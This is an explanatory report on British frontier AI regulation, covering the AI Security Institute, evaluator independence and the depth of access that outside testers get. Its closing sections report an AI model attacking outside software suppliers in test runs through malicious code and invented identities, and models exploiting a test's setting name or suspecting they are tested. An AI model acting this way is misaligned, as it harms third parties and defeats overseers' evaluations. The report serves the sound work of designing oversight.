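In August 2023 the Commons technology committee urged the government to commit that November to a "tightly focused" AI law, as Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* recounts. The Conservative government declined to legislate immediately, but said in February 2024 that voluntary measures would likely be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced systems, according to Computer Weekly. Labour won that year's election with a promise of binding regulation. The Tony Blair Institute's paper *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* reported that the new government was drafting a bill on frontier AI.

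Ministers later became less definite. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the AI Security Institute would get statutory powers. Feryal Clark, then a junior technology minister, answered that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Baroness Lloyd gave a similar answer in the House of Lords that October, when asked about binding regulatory functions for the institute. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records both exchanges. Both questions were about the few most advanced models, and neither answer ruled out powers over them.

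In the House of Lords on 16 June 2026, a peer said that the institute had found ways round the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their launch. The peer added that some of these could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister replied that the institute's tests had allowed the government to advise companies and regulators on their defences, and that sector regulators best understood the risks in their own fields.

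The peer's example shows that the institute's warnings don't bind anyone. It is weaker as an argument for blocking that particular release, because the institute has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested. A regulator that refused any model with a known weakness would have refused them all. Before anyone can sensibly use a power to block models, someone has to decide how easy an attack must be, and how much harm it must make possible, for a release to be unacceptable.

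### The Commons committee's answer

On 22 September 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee sent Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI ten questions, some of them about mandatory tests and the institute's access to models and training data. The four companies disagreed when the committee heard from them on 13 October. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reports that Liam Booth-Smith, Anthropic's head of Europe, called for mandatory rules. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI supported some legal duties, beginning with incident reporting. Google DeepMind's representative said the company's priority was to work on standards, and Meta's pointed to Britain's existing sector regulators.

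The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the same hearing that the institute doesn't certify, approve or reject models. Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, agreed that the whole system is voluntary for now. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, said afterwards that he had meant the session to show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted, so his view of the hearing calls for some caution. The two officials' descriptions of the system don't depend on his view.

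*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. They include the lack of legal powers to gain access to models, the lack of any duty to report incidents, and weak controls on what developers do with a model before release. Another is the lack of an agreed definition of unacceptable harm, without which a regulator could not consistently decide which models to stop.

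The committee proposes an AI Safety and Security Bill for the next parliamentary session. According to a summary by the Society for Computers and Law (SCL), ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept. The institute would supply the technical evidence, and a new, separate regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service already in use. Unlike the EU's rules, these powers would clearly apply during development.

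Developers would also have to give independent evaluators meaningful access. A significant change in a model's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. A model that passes a test in January may have new tools by June, and the original result would then no longer describe the product people are using.

### Why keep the tester apart from the regulator?

The main argument for separating testing from enforcement is that companies will be more candid with testers who cannot penalise them. The committee says that voluntary cooperation and access to talent have made the institute's work possible, and wants to protect both. If the institute's researchers could also halt a product or start a case leading to a fine, a company's lawyers might insist on approving every document and conversation. Engineers would then have less reason to mention a problem that the testers had not asked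 about.

Developers already volunteer information that might be hard to specify in law, such as an early impression that a model is behaving strangely. In the June debate, the minister said the institute had early access because it "is very well respected by developers". A government that relies on goodwill has an interest in believing this, though it may be true. Companies may also cooperate to get free expert testing or to postpone legislation. In those cases, giving the institute regulatory powers would not necessarily remove their reasons for cooperating.

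Separating the institute from the regulator also creates a difficulty. Suppose a company engineer tells the institute about a serious flaw. If the institute passes everything it learns to the regulator, the company has the same reason to keep quiet as it would if one body did both jobs. If the institute keeps its findings confidential, the regulator may allow the release of a model that other public officials know to be dangerous. The law would have to specify which findings the institute must pass on.

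The US Federal Aviation Administration can suspend a pilot's licence, so pilots were reluctant to tell it about their mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has collected their confidential reports instead. It removes the names before sharing the lessons, but confidentiality doesn't cover accidents or crimes. An AI law could similarly let the institute keep ordinary weaknesses confidential but require it to report any finding above a fixed level of danger. Developers would still be guarded about findings close to that level, and those may matter most.

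### Why make the tester the regulator?

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has proposed turning the institute into the regulator. One argument for this is that the institute already has experts who can judge a developer's claims, and a new regulator would have to compete for the same small group of people. If it failed to recruit them, it would depend on the institute to explain every case and might struggle to challenge the institute's experts or a developer's.

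A single body could also act faster, since the people who found a flaw would not have to persuade a second organisation that it was serious. Responsibility would be clearer too. With two bodies, if a dangerous model reached the public, the institute could say that it had warned the regulator, and the regulator could reply that the warning was too vague to act on.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences. A developer would need the first to train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations, the same figure as in the EU's AI Act. Data centres with very large computing capacity would need the second, and would have to track their hardware and know their customers. The third would cover companies that build applications on a licensed model. An AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of a model. The plan would also ban some kinds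 of AI outright, including systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks.

These bans make the plan much more ambitious than a merger of testing and regulation. Someone could support giving the institute legal powers but reject the bans. In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced a separate bill drafted by ControlAI that would prohibit superintelligent systems, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq (2026).

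Merging testing with enforcement would reduce candour, and it could also bias the institute's own judgement. A body that has approved a model has a reason to play down later evidence that the model is dangerous, since the evidence would expose its mistake. It also has a reason to exaggerate the danger if it has just halted a popular product. If separate bodies handle testing and enforcement, each can notice the other's errors. The EU has accepted the risk of bias by letting the Commission order an evaluation, require changes based on the results and then impose a fine. Outside experts and the courts provide some check, though the Commission chooses the experts and a court case can take years.

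| Arrangement | Who tests | Who sets the limit on risk | Who can stop a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office, or experts appointed by the Commission | The Act in general terms, the Commission in each case | The Commission |
| Commons committee's proposal | The AI Security Institute and other independent evaluators | Ministers | A new regulator |
| ControlAI's proposal | The AI Security Institute, as regulator | Its AI Security Board | The same board |
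| British practice in 2026 | The AI Security Institute, with the developer's consent | Each developer | The developer |

In a YouGov poll described in City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*, nearly four in five people supported creating a British AI regulator, and three-quarters supported statutory powers for the institute. Many respondents must have supported both, so these figures don't show whether people would rather give the power to a regulator or to the institute.

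The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, has asked for a single regulator covering all AI, including systems that make decisions about individuals, in its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026). This regulator would have a far wider remit than the one the Commons business committee proposes, and frontier testing would be a small part of its work.

### The ministers' case for consent

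Ministers have mostly defended the present arrangement as flexible. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, the AI minister argued that "static forms of regulation" may not suit future technology. A statute written in 2023 might have concentrated on chatbots and missed agents that break into other companies' computers. The institute could turn its attention to agents without waiting for Parliament. Sector regulators know how hospitals or banks use AI. A former member of the government that founded the institute argued in the Lords in June 2026 that these regulators can weigh AI's risks against their existing duties on growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament (2026)). The speaker opposed a single AI regulator but praised the institute.

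Sector regulators can do little about a model before a hospital or bank starts using it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* notes that these regulators cannot test AI systems before release or prevent a release, and that the law mostly places responsibility on users rather than designers. Parliament could fix the duty to provide access in statute while letting ministers update the list of dangerous capabilities as models change.

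A stronger argument for relying on consent is that Britain may be unable to enforce a legal demand for access. The business committee acknowledges that most advanced models come from companies based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. The following month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that anyone reliant on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

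A British right of access would have subjected Anthropic to conflicting demands from two governments during that dispute. Britain could have threatened a fine or the loss of the British market, while Washington could have threatened the company's much larger business at home. Most companies would probably have obeyed Washington. But voluntary cooperation also failed in that dispute, so the example doesn't show that consent works better. A legal right would at least help when the developer is reluctant and its own government has no objection.

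The government's position has shifted a little. In August 2026 Narayan said he would consider regulation to force testing before release if it became the right mechanism, according to ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. In a letter of 23 September to the business committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". But it has rejected a proposal by members of the Lords for a last-resort power to shut down AI systems and data centres that threatened essential services. The Cabinet Office answered that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off", because people elsewhere could still develop or misuse the same systems.

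By convention, the government replies to a select committee report within two months, so its answer to *Guardrails for growth* would be due in mid-January 2027. Twelve days after the report appeared, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said that the institute would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to 10 Downing Street. His call for checks by independent experts does not settle whether developers could refuse access, since experts could make those checks under either a voluntary or a compulsory system.

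## Separation from the developer: forms of dependence and what removing them achieves

The experts Burnham has in mind would have to be independent of the companies they check. Separation means having no ties through which a developer could influence an evaluator, and an evaluator may be free of some ties but not others. The developer may pay the evaluator, choose it over a rival, set its questions or control what it publishes. The evaluator's staff may have come from the developer or hope to work there. The evaluator may also need the developer's invitation to test the next model.

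These ties can matter even if everyone is honest. Test results are often ambiguous, and an evaluator that depends on a developer may give it the benefit of the doubt without noticing.

### Payment

METR is funded mainly by donations. It refuses donations from frontier developers and their employees, which probably reduces its income, since some of those employees are both rich and worried about AI. Developers do give it free use of their models, which supports its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. It also receives public money from the AI Security Institute, which is one of its donors, and from the EU's AI Office, which pays it for technical help with assessing the risk that people lose control of AI.

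Apollo Research is now a commercial company and, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), generally asks the organisations it works for, including developers, to pay a fair market price, because it thinks a healthy evaluation industry needs fair pay. It refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. These rules stop a developer from buying a particular finding, but Apollo could still lose a customer by publishing findings that customer dislikes.

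Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that even an auditor on a fixed fee may soften its findings to win the next contract. They want audit firms to avoid relying heavily on any one client. In other industries the usual limit is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but so few companies train frontier models that this could be hard to meet. A firm whose only clients were five developers paying equal fees would earn 20% of its fees from each.

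A large consulting company can stay under such a limit and still have a strong interest in the result. Accenture, whose subsidiary Faculty is to evaluate Anthropic's models, also sells services based on them. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to bring Claude to Accenture's corporate customers. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Brundage and colleagues recommend a strict boundary between auditing and other work such as consulting. Apollo's new software business raises a similar question, because the developers it evaluates are also possible customers.

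Some non-profits take developers' money too. Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024, alongside consultations for the British government. Publishing the list lets readers take the conflict of interest into account, though it doesn't remove it.

The AI Security Institute's budget comes from taxes, so no developer can cut it. The separation is not quite complete, because Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are among the backers of a £15 million fund that the institute announced in July 2025 for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). That money goes to outside researchers, not to the institute's testers.

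A government can also make developers pay for evaluations without letting them hire the evaluators. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose a compulsory fee on developers, which an independent administrator would collect and use to pay evaluators as they complete agreed stages of the work. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures, since paying them by the failure would give them a reason to exaggerate. American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their products since 1992, and the Food and Drug Administration still decides which drugs they may sell.

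A voluntary fund gives weaker protection. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove posts, but the board depends on Meta to add more money when the trust runs low. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could pay instead, because insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk. The researchers don't recommend any one method because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

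### Choice of evaluator

Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that failed to get the top rating for a package of mortgages from one credit rating agency could go to another. Kalkar and colleagues warn that AI developers can shop around for evaluators in the same way. They propose that a committee assign evaluators by expertise and rotate among those who are equally qualified. A developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a necessary skill, but it could not choose the replacement.

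In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can order a bank to undergo a review by a "skilled person", and can appoint the reviewer itself while the bank pays. Under the version of SB 813 that California passed in September 2026, the state will check evaluators' independence before giving them official status, but developers do not have to use an evaluator with that status.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that researchers who probe released models without an invitation can lose access or face legal threats. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several developers set up, says its members arrange outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves each company to judge when they are appropriate.

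This can make the published record misleading even if each report in it is accurate. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer may be more willing to commission a review when it expects a good result. If ten companies have weak safeguards and only the two others, with strong ones, commission reviews, the public will read two favourable reports and may think better of the industry than it deserves.

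The UK has only one AI Security Institute, so a developer can't switch to a more lenient one there. It can still choose which governments to give access to, unless the law requires access, as in the EU.

### Control of the questions

The AI Security Institute chooses its own subjects and decides when a model needs testing. It may test a model because it has outperformed all earlier ones on general benchmarks, or because a released system has gained a new tool, such as web search. METR also wrote its own questionnaire for the four developers in its report on internal risks. A commercial firm usually agrees the scope with its client. Apollo refuses work that would misrepresent its research, but a client can still ask a narrow question and publish a truthful answer to it.

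Developers also influence which questions evaluators investigate through the time they allow. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and sometimes get only days. An evaluator with three days has to drop its slower tests, even if it is completely free to choose what to test.

Evaluators can protect their questions by fixing them in advance. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards* describes how the school assesses medical AI systems for a fee. Its assessors settle the clinical cases, expected answers and scoring before they see any of the system's answers, so they can't relax the scoring after a paying applicant does badly. The applicant may correct factual errors but has no control over the ratings. This method suits tests with a set list of questions, but it would not suit a red team, which has to change its attacks as it learns how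 a model reacts.

### Control of publication

METR first tested GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it had no right to report its findings to anyone outside the laboratories, and it asked people not to describe the work as an audit. Under some later agreements, companies reviewed and approved its reports before publication. The four developers in its 2026 report on internal risks had no right to approve the report itself. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits after they commented.

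The four companies kept other forms of control. Each could withdraw without its participation becoming public, up until it approved the use of its confidential information. The companies could also remove confidential details, and METR told readers about a removal only if it judged the information highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR disclosed all of this and stands by its conclusions, but readers cannot tell from the report which company had the weakest safeguards.

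Apollo starts each new project at its strictest level of confidentiality, and someone has to make the case for sharing more. This makes sense for work that could help an attacker. But an outsider can't tell whether Apollo has held back a result because it is dangerous or because it would embarrass a client. Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer should be able to remove only narrowly defined sensitive information. The evaluator would control the rest of the text and say whether the cuts affect its conclusions.

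A developer can ask the AI Security Institute for confidentiality as a condition of access. The institute's own government may also have reasons to withhold a result.

### Staff who come from developers, or leave for them

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the non-profits and government institutes specialising in frontier AI safety together had only a few hundred full-time staff. These organisations compete with developers for the same people. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains that it has to hire researchers who might otherwise work at a frontier laboratory, because judging a developer's safety arguments requires up-to-date knowledge of how the developer trains its models.

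Many of these researchers own shares in a developer. If the company is private, they may be unable to sell the shares quickly when they change jobs. Brundage and colleagues recommend that nobody lead an audit of a company in which they directly hold shares, and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs. Apollo excludes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports.

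General rules for public servants cover government evaluators. American criminal law forbids federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances. For up to two years after they leave government, British civil servants may need permission to take a new job. These rules slow movement between government and industry but don't stop it. Jade Leung worked at OpenAI before she joined the AI Security Institute. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic in October 2025, 15 months after leaving office. The committee that vetted the appointment barred him from lobbying the government until two years after he left office. He said he would give the pay to charity.

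People can also become less independent by working closely with the same company for years, even if they never change jobs. Nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and financial auditors therefore rotate their staff or make them wait before joining a company they have overseen. Charnock and colleagues suggest both measures for evaluators who work inside AI developers.

### The need to be invited back

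METR said in its report on internal risks that its work relies on strong relationships with the companies. This was one reason it let them withdraw quietly and did not contest more of their redactions. Although the AI Security Institute is publicly funded, it also needs the developers' consent.

A simple illustration with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose an evaluator has found a serious weakness that the developer would like to keep quiet. The evaluator values publishing the finding at 10 and future access to the developer's models at 100. If it stays silent, it keeps its access, which is worth 100. If it publishes, it gains 10 but runs a risk *p* of losing access, so on average it ends up with

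10 + 100 × (1 − *p*).

Publishing is worth more than 100 only if *p*, the risk of losing access, is below 0.1. With a 5% risk, publishing is worth 105 and the evaluator publishes. With a 20% risk, it is worth only 90 and the evaluator stays silent. The evaluator will stay silent whenever it believes the risk is above 10%, even if the developer has made no threat.

Public funding doesn't affect this calculation, because no fee appears in it. A compulsory power reduces *p* to zero, so publishing is always the better choice.

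The example leaves out the harm to an evaluator that is caught staying silent. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a leak or an accident will reveal what the evaluator knew, and that this would do 80 in damage to its reputation. Staying silent now carries an expected loss of 20, so the evaluator will publish as long as the risk of losing access is below 30%. A well-known evaluator has more reputation to lose, and a developer that drops it may face awkward questions.

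The example also treats every finding as equally important. An evaluator that valued a finding at more than 100 would publish it at any risk, so the pressure mainly affects findings of moderate importance. An evaluator may also protect future access for unselfish reasons. If the next model is likely to be more dangerous, the evaluator may reasonably think that testing it will do more good than publishing a minor weakness in this one.

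A legal right can guarantee the evaluator a copy of the model, but not the willing help of the people who built it. If 30 of the 100 points depend on that help, the evaluator will publish only if the risk of losing it is below one in three. Some pressure not to publish therefore remains, though it is much weaker than before.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The clearest evidence on the effects of removing an assessor's ties to the companies it assesses comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state has required plants that could pollute heavily to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year and report to the state's pollution regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors.

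In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it agreed with the auditor | A central pool, at a fixed rate |
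| Checks on the auditor | No regular checks | Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate auditors in the second year |

The repeated measurements, called back-checks, followed soon after the auditor's visit and used the same methods. The researchers also had measurements taken at plants in the old system to check the accuracy of the auditors' reports there.

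The old system was largely corrupt. Its auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings were just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors chose numbers that would pass.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Some auditors worked under both systems during the same period and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest people.

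The plants' emissions also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants in the old system. (A standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ from the average.) The drop was modest, but it came mostly from the dirtiest plants, whose owners had the most to fear from the regulator once it had accurate reports.

The auditors got all the changes at once, so the main results can't show how much each one contributed. With random assignment and central payment, auditors no longer had to please the plants, while the back-checks and extra pay gave them a reason to be accurate. A government that copied only the central payment might get a smaller effect.

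Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* attributes officials' interest partly to the researchers, who kept in touch with Indian agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency.

### Credit ratings and changes of job

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay, so it depends more on judgement than a smoke measurement does. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie used a change in how rating agencies were paid to study whether payment affects that judgement. They looked at nearly 800 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's was already charging the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974, when it switched to charging issuers.

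When only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's to the same bonds. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was concentrated in bonds that promised larger fees or came from weaker borrowers, where a generous rating was worth most. The study was not a randomised experiment, so another change that year could have caused the rise. However, any other explanation has to account for why ratings rose at one agency and not the other, and why the rise was concentrated in those bonds.

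Changes of job have more mixed effects. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), by Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues, examined 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Those who later joined law firms that defend clients against the SEC had, on the whole, pursued their cases more aggressively than other lawyers. Private firms pay well for skill, which lawyers can show by winning hard cases. The exception was a group of lawyers based in Washington, for whom there were some signs of going easier on future employers.

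In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found a more worrying pattern among American patent examiners, who granted more patents to firms that later hired them. These patents seemed to be of lower quality, since later patents cited them less. Examiners do technical work out of public view, so they may be a closer comparison for AI evaluators than lawyers in court.

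### Which results apply to AI evaluation

Letting clients choose and pay their evaluators seems likely to have the same effect in AI. The effect appeared both in Gujarat, where auditors measured a physical quantity, and in bond ratings, where analysts gave opinions. If anything, an AI evaluator has more room to be generous than a pollution auditor, because nobody can prove it wrong by repeating a physical measurement.

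Back-checks would be harder to copy for the same reason. If a second team finds a dangerous ability that the first team missed, the first team may have been lazy or biased, or the second may have had better tools and more time. A checker can easily rerun a successful jailbreak on the same version of the model, but failing a second time to jailbreak it would not prove that the safeguards work.

One partial answer would be to test the evaluators. An oversight body could plant a weakness in a model, give the model to several teams, and see which of them find the weakness. This would measure their skill, though an evaluator that knew it was being tested might work harder than usual.

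Gujarat also had a legal limit on emissions and a regulator that could punish plants for exceeding it. Without these, honest reports might not have led to cleaner air. Britain has no such regulator for frontier models, so complete independence from developers would achieve less there than in the EU.

Random assignment requires auditors who can replace one another. Very few teams can judge whether a model would help someone make a virus more infectious, whereas many engineers can measure smoke. If only two teams were qualified, a developer would soon know both well.

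The encouraging result about SEC lawyers may be the least applicable to AI evaluators. Future employers can see a lawyer win a difficult case in open court. Much of an AI evaluator's best work stays confidential, and the people who know how good it was are mainly at the company that received the report. An ambitious evaluator could therefore have more reason to impress the developer than the public. Publishing more evaluations would help correct this by letting evaluators build a reputation for finding problems.

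### Arguments for keeping some ties

Strict separation can make evaluators worse at their job. Brundage and colleagues describe faults that appear only after hours of testing, updates to a model in the middle of an evaluation, and companies that switch to a weaker version without warning when their computers are overloaded. An evaluator that never talks to the developer may mistake one of these problems for a property of the model. Letting the developer read a draft also has a legitimate purpose, since its engineers may spot an error that no outsider could.

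Separation also takes time. An evaluator chosen by a committee has to submit a plan, wait for the committee to compare it with others, and then learn an unfamiliar system. Rotation repeats the last step with each new evaluator. In Gujarat the delay mattered little because a factory's chimney stays much the same from year to year, but an AI developer may change its model several times while a committee is still choosing an evaluator.

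The small number of experts is a harder problem. Excluding everyone who recently worked for a developer or owned its shares might leave almost nobody qualified to evaluate some subjects. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could do a limited technical task under someone else's leadership instead of serving a long waiting period. They admit that this person could lead in name only while the former employee does the real work. They therefore consider making the leader personally sign the findings, a requirement that has improved the results of financial audits.

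These are good reasons for evaluators to talk to developers and hire people who know them well, but much weaker reasons for letting developers choose the evaluator or approve its report, since neither gives the evaluator any knowledge of the model. Payment is a harder case because evaluators need money. METR has shown that a non-profit can work without fees, but donors may lose interest, and public budgets can be small, as the American center's is. Apollo accepts fees for now but leaves open other ways of paying once the industry matures. A compulsory fee on developers could fund far more evaluation without making evaluators compete for their favour, but it would require a new law.

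## Depth of access: what a test from outside can and cannot show

Even an evaluator with no ties to a developer can report only on what the developer lets it see. One team might spend three days sending prompts to a model, while another spends a month with its weights and training records. Both could say they evaluated the model before release, but their reports would deserve different amounts of trust, even if the teams were equally honest.

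### What an evaluator can receive

An evaluator with black-box access sends inputs to a model and reads its outputs. White-box access also lets the evaluator inspect the model's weights and activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works on an answer) and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. Grey-box access lies between the two and might include the probability the model gives to each possible next word.

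At any of these levels, the developer can supply the product with the same safeguards customers will get, switch off the filters that screen questions and answers, or provide a "helpful-only" version without the usual training to refuse.

Evaluators also need information about the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls this "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, training data, documentation, plans for using the model and the results of the developer's own tests. The AI Security Institute (AISI) lacks an important part of this access, because its researchers receive no information about how developers train their top models, according to The Indian Express.

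Time and computing power also limit what evaluators can do. The days or weeks they usually get may be too short to design tests for a particular model and repeat those that go wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, estimates that one part of the company's automated search for jailbreaks used 200,000 hours of computing time on a standard AI chip. A team running 100 such chips day and night would need 83 days to match it.

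### What each kind of access can prove

As far as was publicly known in 2024, outside evaluators of the leading models had worked mainly with black-box access. Casper and colleagues explained why this was not enough. Nobody can try every possible question, so a thousand harmless answers don't prove that a model is safe, and a red team's failure to break a safeguard doesn't prove that the safeguard is sound.

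White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. An algorithm can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the model's answer and use the results to steer the prompt towards a failure. Researchers computed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way on a model with published weights, then found that they also worked on the closed models. Outsiders can use this method without white-box access to the model they are testing, but it works only if the two models share a weakness.

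White-box access can also provide better evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adjust its answers to please conservative or liberal users. A black-box tester can compare the answers given to each group, but only for the questions tried. A white-box tester can check whether the chatbot's activations contain any sign of the user's politics. If they don't, the chatbot lacks the information it would need to flatter users this way. But the tester could have missed the sign, because methods for reading activations are imperfect.

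One of OpenAI's own biology tests shows the value of testing a helpful-only version, which does not refuse questions. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge. Astra scored 63% if refusals counted as wrong answers and 90% if they counted as right. Experts scored 80%, so whether Astra did better or worse than them depended on how OpenAI treated the refusals. OpenAI used the higher figure as a precaution. A helpful-only version could have shown how many of the refused questions Astra could answer.

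A version without safeguards would not show what help a customer could get from the finished product, so a thorough evaluator needs versions with and without them. SecureBio received both for Astra. It measured biological abilities with the filters off, then tested a version with safeguards, which refused 83% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse.

An evaluator may need information about a model's training to interpret its score. Astra got full marks on a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws. In one task, however, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, and broke in using a different published flaw that it remembered. OpenAI concluded that exposure to old flaws during training might have inflated the score, and built a new test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. An outsider could not reliably build such a test without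 knowing when the training data ended.

Records of a model's work can expose a faulty test. In another of OpenAI's biology tests, models had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Staff who read the transcripts found that some early versions of the model had worked this out from the name of a software setting, which contained "single_true". An evaluator who saw only the scores might have attributed the results to knowledge of biology.

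| What the evaluator receives | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The finished product, through an API | These prompts got past the safeguards | The model lacks an ability that it refused to show |
| A version without safeguards | The model can do these tasks | Customers could get the same help |
| The chain of thought | The model wrote in some runs that it suspected a test | It suspected a test only in those runs |
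| Weights, activations and fine-tuning | Strong attacks and further training did not produce the behaviour | No method could produce it |
| Training records and internal results | The developer knew of a fault before release | The model will behave in use as the records predict |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box tests. It treats them as the minimum for any audit because they provide direct evidence of how the system behaves, work on any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues say. Deeper access adds to black-box testing but can't replace it, because a developer's documents may describe a filter that somebody has since switched off, and sending the model a question would reveal the mistake.

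### What governments received

In late 2024, the British and American institutes published their first joint tests of unreleased models, first an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. On the American institute's set of 40 public hacking challenges, Claude solved 32.5% and o1 solved 45%, while the best earlier model in each comparison solved 35%. The American testers also tried publicly known jailbreaks on Claude, and most of them worked. The two institutes called their findings preliminary because their time and resources were limited.

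The American center had stopped publishing its safety reports by August 2026, so the public record for that year is mainly British. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to it. The institute published its findings six days later. Testing could have begun before the announcement, so these dates don't show how long the institute had the model.

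AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos outperformed earlier models. Mythos succeeded in 73% of expert-level "capture the flag" exercises, in which an attacker must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. It was also the first model to complete the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* notes that the network had no active defenders or security monitoring. The test therefore showed that Mythos could take over a poorly defended network, but not whether it could take over one whose staff were watching for intruders.

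The institute tested a newer version of Mythos in May. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it completed the same network attack in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, a rise from three successes to six could easily be luck. The new version also completed a second simulated attack in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that attack before, so this result is firmer evidence of progress.

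The institute tested how GPT-6 Astra behaved as well as what it could do. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so no attack could reach a real system. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked outside software suppliers in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. It wrote malicious code for projects that were not part of the exercise and invented identities to win the trust of their developers. After the institute changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, it attacked suppliers in two of 500 runs.

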